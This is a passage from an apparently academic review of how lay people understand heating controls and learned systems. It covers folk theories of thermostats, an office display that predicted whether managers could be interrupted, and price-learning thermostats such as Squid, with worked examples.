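When it gets colder outside, people with the valve theory turn the heating up, which is the right action in many houses even though their theory is wrong. The thermostat measures only the air around it, and the outlying rooms of these houses get colder when the weather does. A strict believer in feedback sees no need to turn the heating up, expecting the thermostat to hold the house at 20 degrees in any weather.

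This advantage is smaller than it looks, because someone who holds the feedback theory can still turn up the dial when she is cold in the back bedroom. She will go wrong only if she trusts the theory over her own feeling of cold, and Kempton offered no evidence on how many people do that.

Kempton's second example is coming home to a cold house. With an ordinary furnace, the air reaches 20 degrees equally fast whether the dial is at 20 or 26. But a person who has just come in still feels cold at that point, because their clothes, the walls and the furniture warm up more slowly than the air. They will be more comfortable if they let the air go above 20 for a while and then turn the dial back, as the valve theory recommends. Here too, someone with the feedback theory can turn the dial up if they are still cold. Kempton acknowledged that the effect needed measuring but did not measure it.

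The third example, turning the heating down at night, matters most for fuel use. People with the valve theory correctly expect a lower setting to use less fuel. Kempton quotes a woman whose husband reasoned from the feedback theory that turning the heating down saves nothing, because the furnace has to work so hard in the morning to warm everything up again.

The husband counted the work of reheating the house but forgot the hours when the furnace was off. When the residents turn the heating down, the furnace stays off while the walls and furniture give up stored heat. In the morning the furnace has to put that heat back, and the two amounts cancel out. The saving comes from the hours when the house was cooler, because a house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and a house at 20 degrees loses 20 units of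 heat an hour. If the house averages 17 degrees over ten hours, including the time it takes to warm up again, it loses 170 units instead of 200, a saving of 15%.

His error, however, came from lacking a theory of heat loss rather than from the feedback theory. Someone with the valve theory could make the same mistake by reasoning that the furnace will need a much bigger flame in the morning. Kempton thought this less likely, because the valve theory links a low setting directly to low fuel use, and his impression from some interviews was that people with the valve theory were more often right about night-time savings. He therefore warned that converting everyone to the feedback theory could waste far more fuel than it saved.

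The valve theory also has drawbacks. People who hold it adjust the dial more often than they need to, and they waste fuel if they turn it up and forget to turn it down. They would also have to replace their theory to reach the engineer's account, whereas people with the feedback theory would only have to add details. Kempton concluded that it was still unclear which theory was better.

Kempton showed that a person with the valve theory can run a house sensibly, but not that the theory serves people as well as the feedback theory does. That would have required comparing the fuel use and comfort of households holding each theory, but the homes whose thermostat settings were recorded were not the ones where he interviewed people.

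### Beliefs and behaviour in the same homes

In one house in the New Jersey records, residents changed the thermostat setting at around eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, and sometimes left it alone for days. In another, somebody changed it at least once an hour whenever the family was awake, and the settings ranged from 16 to 29 degrees over the two years. Kempton proposed that the first household held the feedback theory and the second the valve theory. He acknowledged in a footnote that the frequent changes might have another cause, such as a family quarrel over the temperature.

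*Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss* draws on interviews with the residents of seven Michigan houses and on two years of records from those houses. The records cover thermostat settings, temperatures, furnace operation, and the opening of windows and outside doors.

A couple in their early sixties said they kept the thermostat at about 17 degrees at night and when they were out, and at 21 or 22 when they were at home, which generally matched the records. The husband explained that the thermostat turns on the furnace to maintain the temperature, and that turning it down saves money because the house loses less heat when the indoor and outdoor temperatures are closer. Kempton remarked that few of his interviewees came this close to the engineers' account.

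Jonelle, a nutritionist, lived in another of the houses with her elderly mother, three grandchildren and occasional visitors. In one April week the settings in her house ranged from 10 to 30 degrees with no daily pattern. After the first interview, Kempton had wrongly expected a regular routine, because she talked about making a habit of turning the heat down before work. He also mistakenly thought she held the feedback theory, because she described the furnace coming back on when the house had cooled.

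In a second interview, the researchers showed her graphs of her own settings and asked about turning the thermostat up to heat the house faster. She said that when she set it to 85°F (29°C), she wanted the house hot, rather than at any particular temperature, and would then turn it back down. She said a "high heat" came out at higher settings, and compared it with preheating an oven. She also said that a small turn of the dial seemed to do nothing and that she had to go further to hear the furnace come on, which fits an on-off switch better than a valve.

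In both homes, people's beliefs matched their behaviour. Kempton called the connection plausible but said that two examples could not prove a cause. He had chosen the examples himself, and with Jonelle he found the match only after he had seen the records and asked a pointed question. Still, the second interview is the most convincing evidence in either study, because Jonelle was explaining her own recorded behaviour.

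Her way of running the house did not obviously waste fuel. The next year a new head of household left the thermostat at a single, slightly higher setting all day, and the house used more energy, according to a rough calculation that allowed for the weather. Because both the resident and the setting had changed, the comparison is weak evidence about the valve theory in general, but it is the only fuel comparison Kempton had.

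Heat loss depends on the area of a heated space's outer surface, but every interviewee who gave a clear answer thought it depends on the volume. One man reasoned that closing off a room in the middle of the house would do little good, because the surrounding rooms would have to keep supplying it with heat. In fact, such a room soon settles at about the temperature of the rooms around it. The mistake never affected what these families did, because the rooms they closed off all had outside walls.

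### Four theories and a more complicated heating system

Many British homes have a boiler that sends hot water to radiators and several ways to control it: a thermostat, a programmer that sets when the heating comes on, an override switch on the boiler, and a thermostatic valve on each radiator that closes when the room is warm enough. Researchers had also extended Kempton's pair of theories by this time. Norman added the timer theory, and others described a switch theory. *The development of the Quick Association Check (QuACk)*, by Kirsten Revell and Neville Stanton, two researchers at the University of Southampton, sets out the behaviour that they expected from people who hold each theory:

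| Theory | What the person thinks the thermostat does | Behaviour they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Switches the heating on and off to hold the chosen temperature | Routine changes tied to events, such as coming home |
| Valve | Controls how strongly the boiler heats | Frequent, irregular changes, above and below room temperature |
| Timer | Controls what share of the time the boiler runs | Settings usually above room temperature, with higher ones left for longer |
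| Switch | Turns the boiler on when set high enough and off when set low enough | Very high or very low settings, or a turn of the dial until it clicks |

Revell and Stanton inferred some of these patterns, because earlier researchers had described long-term behaviour only for the feedback and valve theories. One pattern is doubtful. Revell and Stanton expected people with the feedback theory to leave the heating up at night, yet the couple in their sixties in Kempton's study, who understood feedback best, turned it down every night.

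Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, looked for all four theories among UK householders. They could identify the feedback theory of the thermostat, but the other theories were ambiguous when applied to that device. The timer and switch theories fitted people's accounts of other controls. Those descriptions are correct, since a programmer is a timer and a boiler override is a switch.

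Revell's doctoral thesis, *Mental Models* (2015), includes these case studies and describes mismatches between belief and behaviour. One participant had a feedback model of the thermostat but showed some valve behaviour. Another behaved as the feedback theory predicts without holding that theory. Revell concluded that Kempton's focus on a single device was too narrow. Differences in energy use between households came partly from misunderstandings about how the controls work together. For example, someone who understands the thermostat may turn it up on a cold afternoon and get no heat because the programmer has switched the boiler off. Revell later designed a control panel to correct such misunderstandings and tested it in a heating simulator.

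Goodhew, Pahl and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mental Models* that Revell and Stanton's six householders, who were overseas postgraduates living in the UK, were not a typical sample. They recruited 25 people from a volunteer pool at Plymouth University, all of whom paid their own energy bills. They interviewed each person for up to an hour and asked how they imagined the thermostat working.

Twelve participants described the feedback theory and four the valve theory. The other nine gave accounts too vague to classify, which the researchers called "fuzzy". One of these nine guessed that turning up the thermostat heats the water in the radiator to that temperature. Another said, "I've never really thought of it, it does what it says on the tin."

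The researchers also asked whether people coming home to a cold house should turn the heating up extra high to warm it faster. Nine expected this to work. Only four had described a valve, so at least five made the valve theory's best-known prediction without giving its explanation. This weakens Kempton's estimate, which depended heavily on answers to the same kind of question. A person may turn the dial up high because most things work harder when you turn them up, without having any idea what happens in the boiler. One participant thought turning the dial up would bring a psychological benefit rather than a real one. Another, who relied on portable electric heaters that kept cutting out on high, preferred a lower setting because the warmth was steadier.

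Goodhew and colleagues found it striking that the share of people with the valve theory hardly differed across 30 years and two countries. Their four people out of 25 is close to Kempton's two out of 12, but with samples this small the agreement could easily be luck. The true share behind four in 25 could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. They also cite a firmer figure from a survey in which the Energy Saving Trust, a British advice body, found that 32% of UK householders turned the thermostat up to heat their home more quickly. In the same survey, 38% thought it more efficient to leave the heating on low all the time, which is close to the reasoning of the husband in Kempton's interview.

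The interviews then moved from the thermostat to heat itself, which people knew much less about. When asked where heat goes when the boiler is off, many participants said they had no clue. Six said that it escaped or "evaporated" through cracks, doors and windows, and some of them seemed to mean that warm air rises and drifts out. One imagined heat locked up inside the boiler, ready for release.

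Several householders found it hard to believe that heat could pass through a solid wall. One woman reasoned that it must get through the crevices, because bricks have air in them. Others thought that insulation bounces heat back into the room, or compared it to a wetsuit. Such ideas could affect decisions about insulation as well as thermostat settings, since a householder who thinks solid walls keep heat in has little reason to pay to insulate them. Goodhew and colleagues suggested this link but did not test it.

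### The Quick Association Check

Revell and Stanton wanted to study a person's beliefs and behaviour together using few resources. Their Quick Association Check is an interview with two paper exercises. In one, the participant marks on a chart of a typical week who changes which heating control, when and to what setting. In the other, the participant builds a diagram of the heating system from sticky notes on a blank sheet, with written rules linking the parts. The interviewer then reads each element back, and the participant confirms it with a smiley face, corrects it or marks it with a question mark. An analyst classifies both results using a table like the one above, and a match between them suggests a link between belief and behaviour that is worth investigating.

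Kempton asked people whether the thermostat was like a gas stove. Revell and Stanton worried that this question encourages people to reshape their ideas into something the interviewer can easily classify, so their interviewer instead asks, "Can you think of any other device that works in the same way?"

The people Revell and Stanton tried the method on included a 64-year-old woman who lived with her husband in a four-storey Victorian house. She gave three accounts of the thermostat during a single interview. First she said that the boiler comes on if you turn the dial until it clicks (the switch theory). Then she described a thermometer that senses the air and compares it with the dial (the feedback theory). Later she said that the temperature of the water in the boiler matches the thermostat (the valve theory). Revell and Stanton treat such inconsistency as a finding, perhaps a sign that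 the device gives people confusing clues.

On her chart, the thermostat setting went up and down at irregular times all weekend, which is the classic valve pattern. But the chart also recorded who made each change, and it showed that she turned the heating up and her husband turned it down. Kempton had mentioned this cause in his footnote, and in this house it produced the same pattern that he took as evidence of the valve theory. A researcher with only an automatic log of the settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

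She also used the knob on each radiator only to turn the radiator on or off, even though she believed that the knob slowed the flow of water, which is a valve theory.

For some controls, the two results matched. She used the boiler override as a switch and described it as one. She also described the programmer as a timer, and the chart showed it in use as a timer, but her husband set it. To link belief and behaviour for the programmer, the researchers would have had to interview him.

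Revell and Stanton then tested whether other people would classify the results as they had. Two analysts worked through six controls belonging to three participants. They agreed with Revell and Stanton on 92% of the classifications of beliefs but only 67% of the classifications of behaviour. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. In three of their four judgements about thermostat behaviour, the analysts saw a valve pattern where Revell and Stanton had seen feedback. Revell and Stanton blamed unclear wording, since the analysts tended to choose "valve" whenever a participant mentioned comfort. The test was very small, but it suggests that even trained people looking at the same chart may disagree about what a valve pattern looks like.

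The chart also relies on memory. Participants' spouses broadly agreed with the charts when the researchers checked with them. However, one man living alone had drawn a setting equivalent to 32 degrees while his thermostat was at 21. The researchers attributed this to a mix-up between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

### A year of records from a care home

Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial*, had far more data on behaviour but almost none on beliefs. They studied a staffed building in Portsmouth where people over 55 live in separate flats. In early 2019 a research project replaced the manual radiator valves, which were either fully open or fully closed, with electronic ones that let residents choose a temperature between 10 and 30 degrees. The new valves were the only heating control in the flats, and they sent a reading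 every five minutes and another whenever somebody turned the dial.

The records cover March 2019 to April 2020, apart from a gap between July and October when the communication system failed. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had records from 47 flats. They ranked the flats by how often residents changed the setting. In living rooms, the median number of changes over the period was 2 in the low group, 13 in the middle group and 167 in the high group.

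The researchers compared the middle group to people with the feedback theory because these residents changed the setting more often in cold weather. They thought the high group, many of whom switched back and forth between the lowest and highest settings, did not understand the new valves and were probably still using them like the old ones. They concluded that only half of the residents used the valves in a way consistent with how they work.

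That "half" comes largely from the method. The researchers set the cutoffs so that about a quarter of the flats fell at each end of the ranking, which left about half in the middle group whatever the residents understood.

The interpretation of the middle group is also shaky. According to Kempton, the valve theory recommends turning up the heating when it is cold outside, while people with the feedback theory should see no need to. Aragon and colleagues argue that cold weather can change the temperature a person wants. That is possible, but then the same behaviour fits both theories. In the flat they present as an example of feedback, the room never reached the chosen temperature, probably because the radiator could not provide enough heat. The valve then stays open at any setting above the room's temperature, so we cannot infer from an unchanged setting what the resident thinks the valve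 does.

There are also ordinary reasons for switching between 10 and 30 degrees. Many residents complained that they could not get their flats as warm as before even at the maximum, so someone who understood the valve might well choose 30. The screen lit up only when somebody turned the dial, nothing on the dial showed which direction raised the temperature, and the dial kept turning after the setting reached its limit. Residents paid a fixed charge for heating, so they had no financial reason to choose a lower setting. In the living rooms, they turned the setting up in the morning or afternoon and down at the end of the day, as a thrifty person with the feedback theory would also do.

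Many residents used only two positions on the new valves, probably out of habit, since for years their old valves had only two. The researchers could not follow how people adapted over time because the data had too many gaps, and they talked to residents only informally, on visits to install and repair the equipment. They acknowledged that they did not know which residents had physical or cognitive difficulties that might affect how they used the valves.

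### Why a record of settings cannot identify a belief

Ruth's turn of the dial to 26 degrees had two possible explanations, and a record full of changes has more. The changes may come from the valve theory, a disagreement between two people, or children running in and out in winter, which was one of the reasons Jonelle gave. One belief can also lead to different patterns. Bill's theory implied that he should turn the dial up high, but he felt he shouldn't, so his record would have depended on whether he followed his theory or his conscience that day.

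Frequent changes to a thermostat's setting can be misleading evidence that a household holds the valve theory. Suppose that 100 of 300 households hold the theory and 60 of them change the setting many times a day, as do 60 of the other 200 for other reasons. Holding the theory would then double the chance of frequent changes, from 30% to 60%, yet half of the households that make them would not hold it. Nobody knows the real figures, so nobody can say how much frequent changes should count as evidence for the theory.

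More settings data alone will not explain why people change their thermostats. Kempton had two years of hourly settings and could describe the New Jersey families' behaviour in great detail, but he could not tell the reasons for it from those records. Researchers get further if they record who made each change, as Revell and Stanton's chart does, then show people their own records and ask about particular moments, as Kempton did with Jonelle. They can also look for situations in which the theories lead to different actions. Turning the thermostat well above any temperature the household wants, then sharply down, is stronger evidence of the valve theory than frequent changes are. But someone might also do this because they have learned that they still feel cold when the air has just warmed up.

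### What carries over to devices that learn

None of these thermostats and valves learned anything. A thermostat with setpoint learning has to work from the same kind of record that researchers found hard to interpret, usually without an interview to go with it. If it had learned from Jonelle's dial, it would have had to infer whether 29 degrees was a temperature she liked. In the Victorian house, it might have averaged the wife's and husband's settings and arrived at a temperature neither had chosen. In the care home, up to 9% of the interactions in each group were turns that ended where they began, perhaps because residents only wanted to light up the screen and read the number. A device that learned from every turn would have learned from those too.

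Two findings about people probably apply to learned systems as well. First, daily use does not correct a wrong theory of how a device works. People had lived with ordinary thermostats for decades, and about a third of British householders still turned them up to warm the house faster. Second, people may bring habits from the old device to the new one, as the care-home residents seem to have done. A learning thermostat may therefore start by recording how its owner operated the old one.

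The four theories are incomplete for devices that learn. Whether people think of a thermostat as a valve, a timer, a switch or a feedback device, they expect the same setting to do the same thing on any day. None of the four accounts for the resident's past behaviour. Someone who holds the feedback theory, which is correct for an ordinary thermostat, would expect a dial left at 20 degrees tonight to still be at 20 in the morning, and could not explain why it had moved.

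## A six-week study of an office display that predicted interruptibility

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied a screen at the office door that used what it had learned from data to predict whether a manager could be interrupted. Over six weeks, they interviewed the people who walked past it. The study was an early attempt to follow lay users' models of a learned system over time, and later researchers often repeat its claim that people correct the details of their model but keep its overall structure.

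### The display and the statistics behind it

The study took place in a university's human resources department. Before the screens arrived, staff decided whether to disturb a manager mostly by looking at the door and listening. They stayed out if the door was closed and went in if it was open and they heard no voices. If they did hear voices, their decision depended on who was there and what was being discussed. They would interrupt a chat about last night's football but not a business call. Some staff also checked the manager's online calendar to save a walk down the hall.

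The researchers built a separate statistical model for each of four managers. For three months, each manager received an hourly prompt to report how interruptible they were, while software on their computer recorded keyboard and mouse use, on-screen window activity, nearby wireless access points and sound. The software used these recordings to calculate many candidate features, such as whether a signal was above a threshold or how it had varied recently. It discarded the noisy and redundant features, then searched for the set that best predicted the manager's answers.

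The researchers repeatedly trained each model on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The models matched the managers' answers between 93.8% and 98.2% of the time. These figures make the models look a little better than they were. One manager reported being uninterruptible in 136 of 158 answers, so a model that always predicted "busy" would have been right 86% of the time. Managers presumably also had to be there to answer a prompt, so the figures would leave out times when they were away. Staff often complained that the system could not tell whether anyone was in the office, because the screen could show an absent manager as available.

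The 12-inch touch screens showed a colour between red, for very uninterruptible, and green. Yellow meant that the model gave both answers about equal probability. The researchers borrowed the colours from ceramic door tags, red on one side and green on the other, which the department had introduced years earlier and mostly stopped using.

The software could have kept learning after the three months, but the researchers froze each manager's model so that they could check people's beliefs against a fixed description of the system. Otherwise the models would have kept changing, perhaps at different rates, and the researchers would have been comparing beliefs with a "moving target".

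### How the researchers followed people's beliefs

Nine of the managers' direct reports took part, and one left after two weeks because of a hectic schedule. None knew anything about programming or machine learning. The researchers did not interview the managers about how the system worked, because managers could watch their own estimates all day and even alter them, which is not how most people would encounter such a system.

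The remaining eight worked in two buildings a block apart, four in each. One group saw only the colour. The other also saw up to three features that contributed most to the current estimate, each shown with an icon and a plain description such as "talking detected".

The researchers interviewed each person five times, for 30 to 60 minutes. In the first interview, before the screens went up, they asked how a system like this might work. In the other four, about a week apart, they asked what the system sensed, which inputs mattered most, how it combined them into an estimate, and how this account fitted what the person had seen that week. The interviews therefore covered sensing and acting thoroughly but learning only briefly. They did not cover correcting the system, because the staff had no way to do so.

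The door screens also carried a short survey, which people completed 43 times, 29 in the first two weeks. People reported relying on the display to decide whether to go in only nine times. Average agreement with the estimate was 2.75 out of 5. When the researchers followed up by email, eight of the 15 replies agreed with the estimate, two said that the manager had left the office, and five said that the display had overstated how busy the manager was.

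### Fewer wrong guesses about the sensors

People most often thought that the system used the calendar, talking, and keyboard and mouse activity. Talking mattered in all four managers' models, and keyboard and mouse activity in three. People were wrong about the calendar, since none of the models used the schedule itself, although one responded to calendar windows on the screen. Staff may have thought of the calendar because some of them consulted it themselves.

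Over the study, people named significantly fewer sensors, but the average number they got right hardly changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. Their models became sounder, meaning that a larger share of their beliefs was true, but no more complete. If someone named six sensors at first, two of them correct, and three at the end, including the same two, the soundness of her list would double from 33% to 67% without her discovering any new sensors.

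The interviews themselves may have caused some of the shortening. People were guessing freely before they had seen the display, and by the fifth interview they may have tired of the question. But if they had just cut their answers short, they would have dropped correct sensors as readily as wrong ones.

Participants sometimes ruled things out for poor reasons. One correctly ruled out cameras, but did so because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out audio because the display had not changed while she held a conversation in her manager's office. Her experiment was sensible, and testing one thing at a time works for a light switch, but this model weighed several features together. If the others already pointed firmly to red, a conversation might have made no visible difference.

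The group that saw the features did no better at naming sensors than the group that saw only colours. People who learned of a new sensor from the screen almost never mentioned it a week later, except for audio. The researchers suggest that talking is easier to remember than something technical like a change of window, or that people needed much more exposure. But each group had only four people, so only a very large benefit could have shown up, and the groups also had different buildings and managers. The study therefore gives little reason to think that listing features is useless, though it does suggest that people can easily ignore a short list on a screen.

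### Four accounts that hardly changed

The researchers grouped people's explanations of how the display worked into four types.

| Account | People | How the display gets its colour | What the three months of training were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 2 | A series of yes/no questions, such as whether the manager is on the phone | Helping, somehow, to produce the rules |
| Remote control | 1 | The manager sets it by hand | Nothing to do with prediction; the training program became the remote control |
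| Prioritised cases | 2 | The system recognises the current activity and looks up its importance | Finding out which activities matter most |
| Similarity to average | 3 | The system compares current activity with its usual level | Recording the usual levels |

The account based on averages was closest to the truth, because it included past data, statistics and several sensors with different degrees of influence. The researchers think people inferred it from knowing about the training months and noticing that the colour varied by degrees. Two of the three people who gave this account had never seen the list of features.

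One participant who believed in prioritised cases said the system must be "like a tree", with one branch for yes and another for no. This is close to a decision tree, a standard method in machine learning. More than half of the eight participants spoke of patterns or averages drawn from past data. So people without technical training can form roughly the right kind of idea, at least when they know that the system had a training phase. The researchers suggest that when the choice of algorithm makes little difference to performance, designers might pick one that resembles what users already imagine.

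Every week, each person gave essentially the same account of how the display worked, although the researchers had expected people to revise their accounts as they saw more of it. When the display did something unexpected, people added an input to their account, dropped one, or made an exception. One person, whose manager's screen sometimes jumped between colours, decided that the system had a "confused" state. Another concluded that a calendar appointment overrode everything else.

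The participant who believed in the remote control was the hardest to contradict. This person doubted that a computer could judge something as subtle as interruptibility, and concluded that the manager was controlling the display. Asked why it might be red when the manager was free, the participant suggested that she had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". This participant was in the group that saw the features, and thought the manager was using them to explain her choice so that visitors could decide whether to heed the colour.

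Under that reading, evidence could hardly change the belief, since any mismatch could be the manager's oversight. Something similar can happen when there is no person to blame. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), on long-term use of language models, cites research showing that people forgive a system's errors more easily when they think of it as a social actor that can make missteps. They then keep their mental models despite evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable the system is.

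### Moray's simplified models and "cognitive lockup"

Tullio and colleagues interpreted these results using the work of Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise complex machinery. Moray argued that expert operators form a reduced model of a system that accounts for most of what they see, merging several inputs, or the relationships between them, into one concept.

Moray's later chapter *Mental Workload, Mental Models, and Supervisory Control* explains this with an industrial plant. An operator first merges a set of flows and pressures into the idea of a pump, then merges several pumps into the idea of a cooling system. Each step leaves fewer things to think about, so an expert can run a large plant without checking every instrument, but it also loses information. When something breaks, the operator has to work back from "the cooling system" to one particular part, and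 the simplified model doesn't determine which one.

Cognitive lockup happens when a reduced model becomes ingrained. An operator who meets a fault then tries to fit it into the model instead of rethinking the model. Long experience makes this more likely because it gives people confidence in their model.

The office study fits the idea of reduced models only loosely. Moray's operators can improve their understanding by splitting a merged concept into its parts, whereas the office staff improved theirs by ruling out sensors, without changing their ideas about how the remaining ones worked together.

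Lockup seems to describe the remote-control participant well, but Tullio and colleagues were cautious about applying it because it concerns experts who know how a system normally behaves, and several of their participants said at the end that they had little confidence in their own models. The researchers suggested instead that the feedback was too low-level. The screen listed inputs but did not show how the system combined them or what role training played, so no participant had the information to build a better account.

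A simpler explanation is that a wrong theory had little consequence for the staff, who could look through the door and mostly did. They also rarely discussed the display with each other, so they seldom heard rival theories. Some worried that discussing it would count as "cheating", although the researchers had not discouraged it. Under these conditions, the staff could have kept their theories without being locked into them.

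### Does structure stay put in other studies?

Eight people in one department, all interviewed by the same team, are too few to establish a general rule. The interviews may also partly explain why the participants' models stayed stable. Tullio and colleagues took the stability as a sign of reliable data, since participants had to describe their whole model again each time. But people can remember what they told an interviewer the week before. The woman in the Victorian house gave Revell and Stanton three different accounts of her thermostat in a single interview. Describing the whole model every week may help a person settle on one account.

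The result also depends on how the researchers distinguished detail from structure. They counted the "confused" state as an addition to an existing model, but someone else might say that a person who decides a machine can be confused has changed their mind about what sort of machine it is.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, show how easily a measure can make beliefs look more fixed than they are. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked on 30 questions with AI advice. After each question, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same in 67.3% of cases, and was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. The researchers warn that a belief may change even when the rating does not, because the change is too small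 to report or the person is rounding. These beliefs were about the AI's accuracy rather than its workings, but the warning applies even more strongly to the office study, because a rating can change by one point, while the office researchers recorded a change of structure only when a participant abandoned one kind of explanation for another.

The nearest thing to a retest is the 2012 internet radio study by Kulesza and colleagues. Average comprehension scores did not change significantly over five days of use, whether or not people had received an explanation of the radio's reasoning. Among those without the explanation, however, confidence in their own account rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. The flat scores support the view that use alone teaches people little. They are weaker evidence that the structure of each person's mental model stays fixed, since some individuals' scores rose or fell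 while the average held steady. The questions also tested which action would steer the radio towards a goal, and a person can know that without having any particular theory of how it works. Kulesza and colleagues also mention research on gesture-recognition software, which found that repeated use did teach people the most important aspects of how it worked.

Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, also report that mental models did not change. Their study followed 12 people who used a language-model tool for three weeks to write tweets introducing scientific topics. After about four sessions, participants could anticipate what the tool would produce, and their mental models stayed the same from then on. But "mental model" here meant the role that people gave the tool, such as an instrument or a collaborator, so a participant could keep the same mental model while completely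 changing their mind about how the tool worked.

First impressions of how good a system is do seem to last. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes a study in which people who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. But a person might hold a settled opinion of a system's quality without any theory of how it works.

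Researchers who study folk theories of social media and vehicles report that users' theories change much more. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), on fans who act together to influence platforms' algorithms, reports that users test and update their theories until these become quite intricate and flexible. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), on semi-autonomous vehicles, describes folk theories as continuously revised through use. Part of the disagreement may be over words, since "revised" could cover the dropped sensors and added exceptions that Tullio and colleagues counted as detail. But the circumstances also differ, because fans care a great deal whether their theory works and compare notes, while the office staff did neither.

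### A system that had stopped learning

The display's model had been trained on the managers' answers, not the staff's, and it did not keep learning while people used it. A learning thermostat, by contrast, picks up habits from the person turning the dial.

Freezing the model made the staff's task easier, because any pattern they noticed in the first week still held in the last, and they didn't have to wonder whether the system had changed or they had misread it. Even so, five of the eight never arrived at an explanation based on statistics. When a system keeps learning, a user's mental model of it can be right at first and later go out of date. The summary of *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models*, in which Moray treats a mental model as a network of causes, lists this among the sources of error.

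We can't tell from the study whether people would keep the structure of their models under those conditions. If a device visibly changed its behaviour, they might start to include learning in their explanations, or they might keep adding exceptions. Tullio and colleagues suggested that later work examine how the user's model and the system's model develop together while the system is still learning. Nearly twenty years later, Sanchez and colleagues say it is still an open question how researchers can capture mental models that keep evolving as people use a system.

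## Learning thermostats built by researchers and installed in homes

Tullio and colleagues froze their display's model so that they could compare people's beliefs with something fixed. Two research teams have since studied a harder case, thermostats that keep learning from the people who live with them. SmartThermo ran in 30 British homes in 2015, and Squid ran in ten English homes in 2023 with nearly the same learning algorithm. The researchers wrote the software themselves, so they knew exactly how it worked, whereas the companies that sell learning thermostats keep their algorithms secret.

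Both teams intended their thermostats for homes on a tariff whose price changes every half hour. Such households can save money by heating less when energy is expensive, but few people would adjust a thermostat 48 times a day. Alan (2016) notes in *People’s Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems in Their Everyday Lives*, a doctoral thesis that includes the SmartThermo study, that the smart thermostats then on sale did not account for changing prices. A news release about the project, *Smart thermostat puts energy money saving at household fingertips* (2016), described SmartThermo as a way to control heating by the price people want to pay rather than by temperature alone. This is a little misleading, because users still chose temperatures, and the thermostat learned how their choices varied with the price.

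### A straight line from price to temperature

The algorithm assumes that the temperature a person wants falls in a straight line as energy gets dearer:

setpoint = temperature wanted if energy were free + slope × price

The thermostat has to learn the first temperature and the slope. Whenever the user changes the setpoint by hand, it records the current price and the chosen temperature, then adjusts the line by Bayesian regression. This statistical method starts with a guess and a measure of how uncertain the guess is, and revises both with each new data point.

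Squid's initial model is that users prefer 22 °C when energy is free and 0.245 °C less for each penny a kilowatt-hour costs (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*). This predicts a preference of 19.55 °C at 10p and 14.65 °C at 30p. The radiator valve accepts only half-degree steps, so Squid sets it to 19.5 °C and 14.5 °C.

How far one correction moves the line depends on the uncertainties. Squid starts with a variance of 1 for the free-energy temperature, so that guess could easily be a degree out, and a variance of 0.01 for the slope, which could easily be out by 0.1 °C per penny. A correlation of −0.3 between them means that someone who wants more warmth than Squid guessed probably also cuts back more as the price rises. At a price of p pence, these values combine into a variance V for the temperature the user wants:

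V = 1 − 0.06p + 0.01p²

Squid also assumes that people's choices are erratic, and treats each one as the person's real preference plus random noise with a variance of about 3. After a manual change, it closes part of the gap between the line and the chosen temperature:

share of the gap closed = V / (V + 3)

Suppose Helen comes home at six on Tuesday evening, when energy costs 30p and the setpoint is 14.5, and turns it up to 21. V is 8.2, so Squid closes 73% of the 6.35-degree gap between its line and her setting, which raises the line at 30p to about 19.3. Nearly all the change is in the slope, which flattens from −0.245 to −0.092. The temperature for free energy rises only from 22 to 22.06.

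| Price | Setpoint before Helen's correction | Setpoint after it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 22 | 22 |
| 10p | 19.5 | 21 |
| 20p | 17 | 20 |
| 30p | 14.5 | 19.5 |

Squid holds a manual setting for an hour before it returns to the line, so Helen gets her 21 degrees for that hour. The next time energy costs 30p, she will get 19.5, and she would have to make the same correction about ten times before Squid picked 21 at that price. Her room will also be 1.5 degrees warmer when energy costs 10p, although she has never touched the control at that price. A correction at 10p would have counted for less than one at 30p, because V is only 1.4 at 10p and Squid would have closed 32% of the gap.

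If someone who holds the valve theory turns the control from 14.5°C to 26°C at 30p to warm the room faster, Squid's line relating temperature to price tips upwards. Squid will then set 22.5°C at 10p and 23°C at 30p, heating the room more when energy is more expensive. Turning the control back to 21°C at the same price does not undo this, because Squid learns from that change too and settles on 22°C for that price.

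### Asking what happens tomorrow

A well-chosen prediction task can show whether a person thinks that such a thermostat learns temperatures for prices or for times of day. Suppose that Helen's thermostat keeps a single line for the whole week, as SmartThermo did, and starts from Squid's values. A researcher could ask her on Tuesday night what it will do on Wednesday:

| Wednesday | What the thermostat does | Expected by someone who thinks it learns prices | Expected by someone who thinks it learns times |
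|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pm, energy at 10p | 21 | 21 or warmer | 21 |
| 2 pm, energy at 30p | 19.5 | About 21 | 14.5, as before |
| 2 pm, energy at 10p | 21 | 21 or warmer | 19.5, as before |

Asking what will happen at six tomorrow is no use if energy is cheap then, because people with either belief expect about 21 degrees. Asking about a different hour and a different price separates the two beliefs. But someone who thinks the thermostat stores a separate temperature for each price would also expect no change at 10p, so it is worth asking about the same price at a different hour too.

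Both teams relied on interviews rather than prediction tasks like this one, so their findings depend on how people described the thermostat.

### SmartThermo

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, fitted 30 UK households with a thermostat, a small computer and a tablet for four weeks in February and March 2015. The participants' energy bills did not follow half-hourly prices, so the researchers gave each household an online budget of £100, deducted the cost of its heating at prices between 5p and 35p, and let it keep whatever was left.

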